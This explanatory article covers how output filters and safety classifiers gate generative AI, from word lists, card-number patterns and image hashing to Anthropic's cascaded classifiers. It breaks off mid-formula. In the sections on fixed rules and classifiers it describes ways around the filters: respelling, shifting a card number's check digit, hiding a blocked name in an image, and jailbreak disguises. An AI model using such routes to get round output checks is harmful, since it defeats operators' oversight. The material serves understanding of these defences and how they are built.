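# How policy gates decide what generative AI may output

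## What a policy gate is and where it sits

A policy gate is an automated check between a generative AI model and its user that can stop or change an output before the user receives it. Companies that host chatbots, image generators and coding assistants commonly use these checks, which vendors also call guardrails, safeguards, content filters or moderation. Gates are useful because nobody can list in advance everything a generative model might produce, and Google warns developers that a model may still produce harmful output after safety training and careful prompt design.

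Generation is the step in which the model produces something new in response to a request, called the prompt. A language model writes its answer a fragment of a word at a time and usually chooses each fragment partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers. A policy is a written set of rules that define which outputs are allowed and what happens after a violation. Calling an output non-compliant means only that it breaks the policy in force. For example, if a bank forbids its chatbot to recommend shares, even a sensible, lawful recommendation is non-compliant.

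*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls on AI models in use, describes output filtering as a runtime layer between the model and the user. The layer inspects outputs, and sometimes inputs, and blocks or modifies whatever violates a documented policy. Ansari says it can use fixed rules, separate classifier models, or the generating model's judgement of its own work. In the strict sense, though, a gate sits outside the generating model, because a user who has persuaded a model to write something may well have persuaded it to approve the result.

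### The path of one request

Suppose someone asks a hosted chatbot (one whose model runs on a company's servers) for a satirical flyer about their country's president. They want a drawing of the president asleep on a throne, with the line "Four more years of this will kill us" underneath.

The gate checks the prompt before anything else. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the sequence for Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service where businesses run AI models. The gate tests the prompt against every policy the business has configured, in parallel to save time. If the prompt fails, the service sends the user a message that the business wrote beforehand and discards any output from the model. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, when the filter rejects a prompt to an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud, the call fails with an error code that the developer's application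 must handle.

If the prompt passes, the model generates a response and the gate checks it. On Bedrock, the gate then sends the response to the application unchanged, replaces it with the stock message, or masks part of it. If the flyer's text had included the president's private phone number, the gate could have masked the number and released the rest. Because the prompt is checked before the model generates anything, a customer pays only for the check when the gate blocks the prompt. When the gate blocks the response, as it did with the flyer, the customer also pays for the generation, even though the user never sees the result.

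Many chatbots show an answer while the model is still writing it, so the gate must either delay the text or let the user see it before it has been checked. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Bedrock by default holds back each chunk of text until the scan finishes. A business can switch to a second mode that sends chunks at once and scans them in the background, but the user may then read the offending text before the gate stops the rest. Masking details such as phone numbers does not work in that mode, presumably because they would already be on the screen. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a response is interrupted, the programmer receives the text so far, then a stop marker reading "refusal" and a category such as cyber harm. For pictures, OpenAI checks all text and images that go into its image tool, and then checks the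 final image before the user sees it.

The last step is a log entry. *PRIME Guardrails*, a proposed design for gates on text and image systems, includes a component that records past decisions, the reasons for refusals and sudden rises in risk, so that auditors can check the gate for consistency. A log does not have to include the user's words. Microsoft, for example, states that it does not store prompts or completions for content filtering.

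### Three verdicts on the same flyer

The discussion so far has treated the check as a black box that returns yes or no. How the check reaches that answer matters a great deal, as the flyer shows.

If the gate uses a word list that includes "kill", it blocks the flyer. The list contains no information about whether the word refers to actual killing, or who is killing whom. Even for a single word, the right decision can depend on context. *PRIME Guardrails* gives the example of "shooting", which might be fine in a sports application but not in a news one.

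If the gate uses a classifier, it will probably release the flyer. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score how likely a text or image is to break the policy. The gate acts on scores above a set threshold. If scores run from 0 to 1, the threshold for violent content is 0.5, and the flyer scores 0.2, the gate releases it. Some gates use grades instead of numbers. Microsoft's filter sorts content into four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high), and the threshold is one of those levels.

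A gate can also apply rules for particular countries. Some states punish insults to their head of state, and a company may decide to withhold such material from users who appear to be there. The gate then blocks the flyer for a user in one country and releases it to a user in another.

None of the three has malfunctioned, but whether any of them has made an error depends on the policy. A false positive is a compliant output that the gate blocks, and a false negative is a non-compliant output that it lets through. If the policy permits political satire, the word list has produced a false positive. If the policy for one country forbids mocking its president, the classifier that releases the flyer there has produced a false negative, even though the same score and threshold led to the right decision elsewhere.

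Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. At 0.1, the gate would catch more threats but also block this flyer. At 0.9, it would rarely block satire but would let some real threats through. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, describe the extremes formally. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard as a function that takes a prompt and an output and returns 1 for block or 0 for pass. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output the model can produce, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a guard that blocks everything is sound and one that passes everything is permissive. Achieving both is harder, and Amer and colleagues prove that for some policies nobody can build an exact guard.

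### Decision and enforcement

Once there is a verdict, another piece of software has to withhold the flyer, mask a line of it or send it on. People who design access control, the systems that determine who may open which file, have long kept deciding separate from enforcing. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), a manual for US federal agencies, calls the component that computes the verdict the policy decision point and the component that carries it out the policy enforcement point. In its hospital example, only authorised medical staff may open patients' records. When a member of the support staff tries to open one, the decision point denies the request based on the person's role and the type of document, and the enforcement point keeps the file shut. The two may run on different machines, and one central decision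 service can supply verdicts to many enforcement points.

Gates around language models also separate the decision from the action that follows. Oracle's cloud service distinguishes classification, which identifies a risk, from what the surrounding application does about it: block, warn the user, redact, record the event or ask for a review. On some of Oracle's dedicated servers, the customer can choose between a mode that only reports and a mode that blocks, so the user can get the flyer in the first mode but not the second, even when the decision is identical. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) takes the separation further. It presents a downloadable classifier that returns a conclusion and its reasoning, and lets developers decide how, if at all, to use them. Microsoft builds the separation into its settings, where each control specifies a risk to detect, the points at which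 to scan for it, and the action to take on finding it.

The distinction helps diagnose mistakes. If the satirist's flyer disappears, the classifier may have scored it wrongly, or the company may have attached too harsh a response to a sensible middling score. Retraining the classifier would fix only the first fault. Enforcement options also include rewriting the output or passing the request to a weaker model.

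Hu and colleagues point out that an organisation's rules usually start as ordinary prose, which may be ambiguous, and that someone has to translate them into a form a machine can enforce before either job can begin. A policy might read "no incitement to violence". The word list containing "kill" and the classifier with its threshold are two translations of that rule, so some of the disagreement over the flyer arose in translation, before anyone requested the flyer.

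### How a gate compares with a reference monitor

The reference monitor is an old ideal in computer security for components of this kind. It is a mechanism that checks every attempt by any user or program to reach protected data. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, which reproduces an entry from the US government's catalogue of security controls, requires the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A gate around a language model can run every time, though many do not. It resists tampering in one sense but not in another. A gate that contains a neural classifier is too large to analyse and test completely.

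Whether a gate checks every output depends on how the system is built and what its operator prioritizes. Microsoft documents that when its filtering system is down or too slow, the request still completes unfiltered, with an error message in the response. This keeps the service available but no longer guarantees that every output is checked. Oracle cautions customers not to assume that every call to a model passes through the guardrail, since someone has to connect the two. OpenAI's moderation service, as Ansari describes it, is a separate endpoint that developers call before or after generation, and a developer who never calls it has no gate of that kind. Bedrock's background scanning runs on every chunk of output, but some chunks are delivered before the verdict. An operator could close all these gaps by routing every request through the gate, holding each output until the verdict, and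 refusing to answer when the gate is down.

A user of a hosted chatbot cannot edit the gate's code or word list, but can choose the words the gate reads. A patient satirist can try many phrasings and keep the one that scores lowest. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a security analysis of AI agents, argues that placing a check outside the model is necessary but not sufficient, because a second model used as a monitor receives text that the monitored agent controls. Of twenty controls, including output filtering, Ansari rates thirteen as adequate against a user with few resources and three against a user with the resources of a state. The company operating the service can reconfigure the gate, and Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against an operator with a state's resources.

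Larger gates are also harder to inspect. Two people could read a list of three hundred banned words in an afternoon and agree on what it blocks, but nobody can do that with the larger version of OpenAI's downloadable classifier, which has about 120 billion parameters. Testing covers only a sample of its behaviour. Amer and colleagues prove that when a policy forbids infinitely many outputs, no algorithm can take the code of an arbitrary guard and decide whether it catches them all. Proofs about particular guards are still possible, especially for simple ones, but no inspection tool can work for every guard, and buyers have to rely on measured error rates.

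### Four things that resemble a gate

A user who asks for the flyer and does not get it will often blame "the filter". The cause may lie somewhere else entirely.

The most likely alternative to a gate is a refusal that developers trained into the model, which the model generates like any other answer. It can look identical to a gate's stock message on the screen, but in Anthropic's interface, programmers receive a refusal by the model as ordinary text, while an intervention by the streaming classifiers carries the special stop marker. Users can sometimes argue a model out of a refusal, and Ansari cites research showing that fine-tuning, a further round of training on new examples, can disable safeguards inside a model. Controls that the platform runs outside the model can survive fine-tuning. Companies tend to use both kinds of safeguard. OpenAI, writing about protection against cyber abuse,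 lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats as separate layers.

A system prompt is the text that a business places ahead of the conversation to instruct the model, for example "Do not produce political material." It may quote a policy word for word, but it doesn't enforce the policy, because the instruction works only while the model complies with it. *Ring-0 by Default* attributes this weakness to the rule reaching the model in the same input as the untrusted text it is meant to control. That text can therefore override the rule, however carefully the rule is worded.

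Removing material from the training data takes effect much earlier than a policy gate. If a developer removed every picture of the president, the model would draw a stranger on the throne. The user would still get a flyer, though a useless one, and no decision would be made or logged. The removal applies to every user in every country, and putting the material back takes more training. It also remains in effect when a developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download, whereas the gate stays on the developer's servers.

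Account bans and takedowns respond to misuse after it happens. Ansari lists suspension as a separate control, with steps that run from slowing a customer's access to suspending it and then ending it, and Microsoft monitors for abuse separately from its content filter. A ban cuts off a person's access, and a takedown removes a copy already in circulation, so neither can stop the first flyer from reaching the user who asked for it. A gate's log can still help a company decide whom to ban, for example when the same account triggers the gate forty times in an evening.

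## Fixed rules: word lists, patterns and matching

The rule-based layer of a gate applies explicit tests with no learned judgement. The word list that blocked the flyer over "kill" is the simplest example. Other tests check for patterns of characters, copies of known images, or long passages that match existing text. A fixed rule always gives the same verdict on the same output, and the operator can usually trace that verdict to one line in a file.

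### Word lists

With an exact word list, the software splits the output into words and looks each one up. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes the version in Bedrock. A business can switch on a list of profanities that AWS keeps updating, and can add up to 10,000 entries of its own, such as competitors' names. Each added entry can be up to three words long. The business also chooses whether a match blocks the text or only produces a report.

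Exact matching is easy to dodge with odd spelling, so many filters first normalise the text, converting variants to one standard form. *Denied words*, a help page for the chatbot platform Ingenious AI, describes a filter that ignores capitals and punctuation. A ban on "crypto" also catches "CRYPTO" and "crypto!". The filter does not match parts of words, so "cryptocurrency" passes. Partial matching would catch it but also block "cryptography".

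Normalisation can also turn digits back into the letters they resemble, so that "k1ll" becomes "kill". Each extra step catches more evasions but also causes new false matches. If the software converts 5 to S, for example, the A55, a main road in north Wales, becomes "ass".

Normalisation can't help when the wording itself changes. If the satirist rewrites the flyer's line as "Four more years of this will be the death of us", or puts the original line in French, the list won't match it. The operator can add more phrases in more languages, but has to think of each one in advance. Even so, officials in some places still favour keyword lists, and China's standard for generative AI services calls for providers to keep one.

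### Patterns, and a filter for payment cards

Payment card numbers are too numerous to list, but they follow a format that a regular expression can describe. A regular expression is a short formula for a set of character strings, and software can search a text for anything that fits it. Amazon Bedrock lets customers write their own regular expressions and also offers ready-made detectors for personal data, according to AWS News Feed's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock now available with new safety filters* (2024).

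Suppose a shop wants to stop its chatbot from revealing card numbers. Most card numbers have sixteen digits, often written in groups of four, so an engineer might write the pattern `\b(\d ?){15}\d\b`. `\d` stands for any digit, and the space and question mark allow a space after it. The `{15}` repeats this fifteen times, and the last `\d` is the sixteenth digit. The `\b` at each end stops the pattern from matching part of a longer unbroken number.

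This pattern also matches every sixteen-digit order number. To tell the two apart, the engineer can add the Luhn checksum, a piece of arithmetic that card issuers build into their numbers to catch typing mistakes. Take 4111 1111 1111 1111:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. In a sixteen-digit number these are the first, third, fifth and so on from the left, so the 4 becomes 8 and seven of the 1s become 2s.
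2. If any doubled digit comes to more than 9, subtract 9 from it. None does here.
3. Add everything up. The doubled digits give 8 + 14 = 22, the eight untouched 1s give 8, and the total is 30.
4. Accept the number if the total is divisible by 10. This one passes.

For any first fifteen digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits makes the total divisible by 10, so the checksum rejects about nine in ten arbitrary numbers. If the chatbot writes 1,050 sixteen-digit numbers in a week, of which 50 are real cards and 1,000 are order numbers, the pattern alone flags all 1,050, and about 95% of its alarms are false. With the checksum, the filter still flags all 50 cards but only about 100 order numbers, so the share of false alarms falls to about two in three.

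Some false alarms are harder to remove. The number in the example is one that programmers use to test payment systems, so the filter would block a harmless tutorial that contains it. If the engineer widens the pattern to include American Express cards, which have fifteen digits, it also matches the serial numbers of mobile phones. Those have fifteen digits too and use the same checksum, so checking it removes none of them. Requiring the number to start with 34 or 37, as American Express numbers do, would remove most.

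The filter also misses some real card numbers. Its pattern allows spaces but not hyphens, so 4111-1111-1111-1111 passes until someone amends the pattern. A number written in words also passes, as does one that the chatbot splits between two messages. The checksum creates another gap. If a user asks the chatbot to print the card number with its last digit raised by one, the total becomes 31 and the filter releases the number, which the pattern alone would have caught. The user then subtracts one to recover the real number.

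### Matching known images

Companies that want to detect known images of child sexual abuse compare hashes, which are short strings that software computes from files. Specialist organisations supply lists of hashes of known illegal images. Companies generally can't keep copies of the images to compare against, because possessing them is a crime.

Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a paper by the UK's communications regulator, describes two kinds of hash, cryptographic and perceptual. With a cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel gives a completely different string, so a match reliably means that the files are identical, but someone can escape detection by resizing the picture. A perceptual hash is designed to stay nearly the same after small changes to the picture. In Ofcom's simplified example, the software turns the image grey, shrinks it and divides it into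 a five-by-five grid of squares. It writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, then joins the digits to form the hash, in this case 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011.

To compare two images, the software counts the positions at which their hashes differ. This count is called the distance. If someone adds a small logo that brightens one square past the average, the distance between the old hash and the new one is 1. The operator sets a cut-off, and any distance at or below it counts as a match. PDQ, a hash method that Meta released for public use, produces 256 binary digits. The recommended cut-off is 31 differing digits, according to documentation on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages. If the digits were random, two unrelated images would differ in about 128 places, far above that cut-off.

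Real images are less random than coin tosses, and large areas of plain background make accidental matches more likely. PDQ therefore also computes a quality score, and the same documentation recommends discarding hashes that score 49 or less. Ofcom shows two ordinary, unedited photographs that look nothing alike but have the same hash under another method, Apple's NeuralHash. It also notes that people can alter an image so that it looks the same but no longer matches. Raising the cut-off for a match catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures. Ofcom's draft guidance advises services that match loosely or use unverified hashes to have people check a larger share of the matches.

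The more serious limit for a generative model is that hashing compares whole pictures, not the things they depict. Ofcom gives the example of two very different photographs of the same hamburger, which should not match. A newly generated image of abuse is not on any list, so it would match only if it looked very similar to a known one. Hash matching is therefore most useful for checking what users upload. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes users who upload illegal images and ask the model to describe them. The company uses hashes to find known images and a classifier to find new ones. In a letter to the US Senate, OpenAI says it checks image uploads in all its products against hashes from Take It Down, a service for removing sexual images of children, although some customers can qualify for an exemption.

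### Matching long copied passages

A model can reproduce text from its training data word for word, which may infringe copyright. The best-documented filter against this is in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. GitHub's *Preview*, a blog post from 2022, describes a setting that blocks any suggestion of 150 or more characters that matches public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. The filter needs a minimum length because thousands of programs contain the same one-line loop, while two or three identical lines in a row are more likely to be a copy.

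According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot compares a suggestion and the code around it against an index of all public repositories on GitHub. The comparison covers about 150 characters, and typically less than 1% of suggestions match. The index leaves out private projects and code on other sites, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months, so code published last week may be missing.

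Exact comparison can also miss a copied function if the model renames one variable throughout, even though the program does the same thing. A match does not prove infringement either, because many public projects have licences that allow copying. GitHub therefore lets most users choose between blocking matches and seeing a reference to the original, with its licence if GitHub has found one. The same method would work for novels or song lyrics if the company had an index of the protected texts.

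### Rules in formal logic

Some policies depend on conditions rather than particular strings. An employer might want its chatbot to describe parental leave correctly, which no word list could check. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a tool for this. The business uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the tool extracts rules from it in formal logic, a notation in which software can prove whether one statement follows from others. Staff review and test the rules before using them.

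AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this rule as an example: `(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`. It means that anyone who works full-time and has been employed for more than twelve months is eligible for parental leave. Suppose an employee tells a chatbot that they work full-time and have been there for 18 months, and asks whether they can take leave. The chatbot answers yes. Several language models separately translate this exchange into values for the variables: full-time is true, tenure is 18, and the answer claims that eligibility is true. A program called a solver then checks the claim against the rule and returns "valid". If the chatbot had answered no, the solver would have returned "invalid" and the rule that the answer contradicts.

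The solver's step is mathematically sound, so the verdict is right if the rules and the translation are right. No classifier can offer that guarantee. But either the rules or the translation can be wrong. Suppose an employee with six months' service asks the same question and the chatbot wrongly says yes. The rule states who is eligible but not that everyone else is ineligible, so the wrong answer doesn't contradict it. The tool would return "satisfiable", meaning that the answer could be true or false under the rules. For the tool to return "invalid", someone has to add that everyone else is ineligible.

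Language models do the translation, so it can be wrong. AWS scores each translation by the share of models that agree on it, and the customer sets the minimum score. If three of five models agree, the score is 0.6, and a customer who requires 0.9 gets a warning that the text is ambiguous. But the models could all make the same mistake. AWS also warns that a "valid" result covers only what the variables capture. Its example is a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the claim may pass.

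These limits make the method much more suitable for leave, loans and refunds than for hate speech. An engineer could define a variable called `isIncitement`, but a language model would still have to make the hard decision about whether it was true. The checks also handle only US English and cannot run on an answer while the model is still writing it. They return findings but never block anything themselves, so the customer's application has to act on the findings.

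### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". It showed the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same behaviour with the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Users then found that the names Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect.

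The evidence suggests that a fixed list outside the model caused the failures. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed them to a hard-coded filter and found that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's developer interface. The filter evidently checked outputs as well as prompts. 404 Media reported that the chat also failed when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left, a prompt that contains the name only in reverse.

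OpenAI explained the block on only one of the names, "David Mayer", which it had unblocked by 3 December. Ars Technica reports that the company told The Guardian that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name". In The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, OpenAI added that the tool had flagged the name for privacy protection. A spokesman said that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy, but he would not discuss individual cases.

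The reasons given for the other names are therefore mostly inferred. The best-supported one concerns Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. Ars Technica reports that the dispute ended when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Turley had complained publicly about an invented harassment allegation, but he told 404 Media that OpenAI never contacted him. Zittrain said he had never asked for a block. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* argued that no one outside OpenAI knew why each name was there, and criticised the list as a cheap way to avoid legal threats.

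If the aim was to stop false claims about Hood, the rule was too broad, because it also blocked true statements about him and anything about other people called Brian Hood. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class register. The New York Times pointed to an earlier case, in which a theatre historian called David Mayer spent his last years with frozen payments and disrupted travel because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used that name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether the two cases were connected, but in both, a system matched a name without distinguishing between the people who shared it.

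Outsiders could also use the list to stop ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint type in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner could keep ChatGPT from reading a page by adding one of the names to it.

### Where fixed rules are still useful

The episode also shows why companies keep using such rules. A company facing a legal deadline can add a name to a list or remove it in minutes, whereas retraining a model takes far longer and might not work. Looking up a word takes almost no computation compared with running a second neural network on every answer, and engineers can test a rule thoroughly before turning it on.

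The advantage in auditing mostly benefits the operator. OpenAI's staff could presumably read the list of names, while everyone else had to reconstruct it by trial and error. Even the operator may be unable to check the entries in a database of image hashes. Ofcom notes that it can be difficult or impossible to confirm why a hash is there when possessing the original image would be illegal.

Rules are insensitive to context, but classifiers can be too. Google reports that when it launched Perspective, its classifier for toxic comments, the classifier gave too high a score to comments that merely mentioned certain groups, because words such as "gay" and "Muslim" often appeared in abusive comments. An operator can fix a bad entry in a word list by deleting it, but fixing the same fault in a classifier may require new training data.

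Still, rules alone cannot enforce a broad policy. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* that hand-written rules do not generalise to complex, nuanced safety policies. Their employer, the games platform Roblox, has 25 categories of violation that nobody could reduce to a list of strings, including harassment and "real-world sensitive events".

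A fixed rule works best when the string or file is itself the violation, as a card number or a known abuse image is in any context. Slurs usually qualify too, though a history lesson may need to quote one. Threats, harassment and incitement depend on who is speaking to whom and why, so a gate needs a classifier for them, and a keyword match is at most a reason to look more closely. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends that developers combine hash matching for known images with classifiers for new ones, and use keyword detection and blocked web addresses as further signals.

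## Classifiers trained on a fixed policy

A classifier traditionally learns its policy only from labelled training examples. Nobody can read or edit the policy inside the finished classifier, so a company that changes a rule has to produce new examples and retrain it. Some newer classifiers take the written policy as input instead, but classifiers of the older kind still protect some of the most capable models on the market.

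### From moderation services to Llama Guard

The earliest tools of this kind, such as Google's Perspective and the free software Detoxify (2020), scored comments that people had written. OpenAI and Microsoft later offered developers moderation services that score text against a fixed set of categories, such as hate or violence.

In 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter language model it had retrained to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 2 and 3 followed in 2024, and other developers built competing models, including Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard.

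*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these tools on public tests. It reports F1 scores, each the harmonic mean of recall (the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that are correct). A classifier with 90% recall and 50% precision, for example, scores about 64%. On six tests of harmful prompts, OpenAI's moderation service averaged 36.7%, the first Llama Guard 69.7%, Llama Guard 3 78.9% and WildGuard 84.2%.

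The averages make the progress look steadier than it was. OpenAI's service scored 79.0% on a test OpenAI built, slightly better than the first Llama Guard, but only 9.6% on HarmBench, a test made of requests for dangerous or illegal help. A classifier with a fixed policy does best on tests that share its policy, so a low score can mean that its policy differs from the test's.

### How categories become a score

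Choi and colleagues also trained their own classifier, ExpGuard, for finance, medicine and law. They began with thirteen categories of harm, including fraud, privacy violation and unqualified professional advice, plus one for harmless text. They gathered 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had a language model write harmful and harmless prompts using them. One harmful prompt is a request for ways to hide "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so hiding one could mislead investors. A classifier trained on everyday text might easily let the prompt through.

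Three language models from different companies then labelled each example, explaining their reasoning before choosing a category. The researchers kept an example only if at least two models chose the same category. They discarded an example if one model chose violence, another harassment and the third hate speech, even though all three had labelled it harmful. This rule removed 4.8% of the specialised examples. It makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes the kind of ambiguous case that a gate will have to classify in real use.

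Conversations from public collections brought the training set to 56,653 examples. The categories helped sort these examples, but the finished classifier predicts only "safe" or "unsafe".

During training, the classifier outputs a probability that each text is unsafe, and a formula called binary cross-entropy uses these labels to compute a penalty. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. If the classifier gives an unsafe text a 0.9 probability of being unsafe, the penalty is about 0.1, and if it gives 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6. The training software adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower the total penalty over all the examples.

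The score therefore estimates how likely the labellers would have been to call the text unsafe, not how much damage the text could do. A crude insult might score 0.99 because it resembles hundreds of training examples, while a subtle question about nerve agents might score 0.4.

The labels also reflect policy choices that others might make differently. One example labeled harmful in the dataset is a question about how to guarantee a profit by placing bets with several bookmakers. According to the accompanying explanation, this isn't always illegal, but many betting platforms forbid it. A classifier trained on that label will tend to block the question even if the business using it doesn't care about bookmakers' terms of service.

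### Accuracy in medicine, law and finance

Choi and colleagues tested ExpGuard and its competitors on 2,275 specialised examples. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.5% on prompts and 0.6% on responses, and Perspective did no better. Microsoft's scored 14.1% and 2.6%. The language models did much better:

| Classifier | F1 on prompts | F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 59.3% | 46.5% |
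| Llama Guard 2 | 75.5% | 75.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1% | 84.2% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 77.4% |
| ExpGuard | 93.3% | 92.7% |

Medicine was the weakest field for the first Llama Guard, at 41.2% on prompts and 23.7% on responses.

The scores near zero probably result more from policy than from jargon. Perspective detects toxic language, and a polite question about disguising losses contains none. ExpGuard also had an advantage because the same procedure produced its training data and the test.

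When the researchers retrained ExpGuard without the specialised examples, its score on prompts fell to 85.3%, roughly level with WildGuard, while its score on responses fell only from 92.7% to 92.0%. Specialised training data therefore helped mostly with prompts, perhaps because responses tend to explain what is only implicit in a prompt's jargon.

The figures for medicine and law need more caution than those for finance. People with banking experience checked the finance labels and agreed very closely with the language models. But these checkers were among the paper's authors, and they reviewed labels that the models had already assigned, which makes agreement more likely. No doctors or lawyers checked the medical and legal labels, so the scores in those fields measure agreement with three language models. All the examples are in English.

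The team also disguised harmful prompts using jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Llama Guard 3 and some other classifiers caught more of the specialised prompts after they were disguised than before. The researchers suspect that these classifiers had missed the harm in the original prompts and were reacting to the odd form of the disguised ones. This reaction helps somewhat against known jailbreaks, but an attacker can look for a disguise that is new to the classifier.

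### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to build a gate that would withstand days of attack. Their policy, which covered help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, was much narrower than Llama Guard's. They concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on most harmful questions in a field. An amateur trying to make a weapon would need many detailed, correct answers and probably couldn't tell which ones were wrong, so a method that works every time would be much more useful than one lucky answer.

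The process starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of what is allowed and what is forbidden. For chemical weapons, for example, it allows explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, but forbids acquiring restricted chemicals. The allowed items matter as much as the forbidden ones because without them, a classifier can learn to treat any mention of chemistry as suspicious.

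The team then generated training data from the constitution:

1. A language model without safety training wrote prompts covering every category on both sides of the list, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removed any answers that were accidental refusals.
3. Software multiplied the examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreaks, and a language model invented further attacks.
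4. The team mixed in ordinary harmless text, which it collected from contractors and not from customers' conversations.

From this material it trained two classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt and estimates whether it is harmful. It also learned to block prompts that ask the model to answer in a coded form, since the output classifier could miss harmful content written that way. The output classifier reads only the answer and produces a new score after each token (a word or part of one). If the score passes the threshold, the gate stops the answer there.

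The output classifier is awkward to train because the labels apply to whole answers, while the gate has to act on unfinished ones. The team trained it to predict, after every token, whether the complete answer would be harmful. In one version, the score at each point is the highest probability so far, so it never falls. This matches how the gate works, because a decision to stop can't be reversed.

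The version of the classifiers intended for real use blocked over 95% of the jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It also raised refusals on Claude's live traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 38 extra in every 10,000, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, both large increases for a narrow policy.

In the best-known test, nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of attacks, but the test used an earlier prototype that refused far more often. Anthropic invited 405 people to try, offered rewards of up to $15,000, and gave them ten forbidden questions. No attack got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but only because a bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had correctly flagged the response.

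### Reading the answer together with the prompt

Further testing showed that separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer could miss attacks that disguised harmful content so that neither looked suspicious by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system that Anthropic built in response.

Disguising content gives the attacker worse answers, because the model has to handle the disguise as well as the task. The researchers tested two such attacks on a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The large gap between the attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that somebody could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

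The replacement is an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it. It considers the prompt each time, because an answer that seems innocent by itself may look harmful next to the instructions that produced it. In the version tested, a single exchange classifier replaced both older classifiers.

The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run because it used Claude Haiku 3.5 for the whole job, a larger model than the small one used for the old output classifier.

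### The cascade

Most requests to a chatbot have nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-intensive classifier on every one is wasteful. Anthropic's next system first scores every exchange with a classifier that needs less computation, and sends only the flagged ones to the more intensive classifier, which makes the final decision. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't block anyone, so engineers can set that stage's threshold low.

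Suppose the second-stage classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first-stage classifier uses about a third of that, and the first stage escalates about 10% of traffic to the second. The average is then 1/3 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43 units per exchange, less than half the compute needed to run the second-stage classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for about 77% of the 0.43. If it escalated 40% of traffic, the average would rise to 0.73 units, and at 67% the cascade would save nothing.

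Cunningham and colleagues report that the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient second-stage classifier gave a threefold reduction by itself, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the simple calculation suggests.

A cascade misses any harmful exchange that its first stage doesn't pass to the second. If each stage catches 95% of the harmful exchanges that reach it, the system catches about 90% overall. Anthropic therefore set the first stage's threshold so that the vast majority of the attacks it knew about would reach the second stage.

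### Probes on the model's activations

The first stage used three-quarters of the compute, so it was the obvious place to save. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer as it processes a token. These activations already contain a good deal of information about what the text means. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes them as input, so the gate doesn't need a second language model to process the text again.

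The formula for the probe is:

`p = σ(W · ψ + b)`

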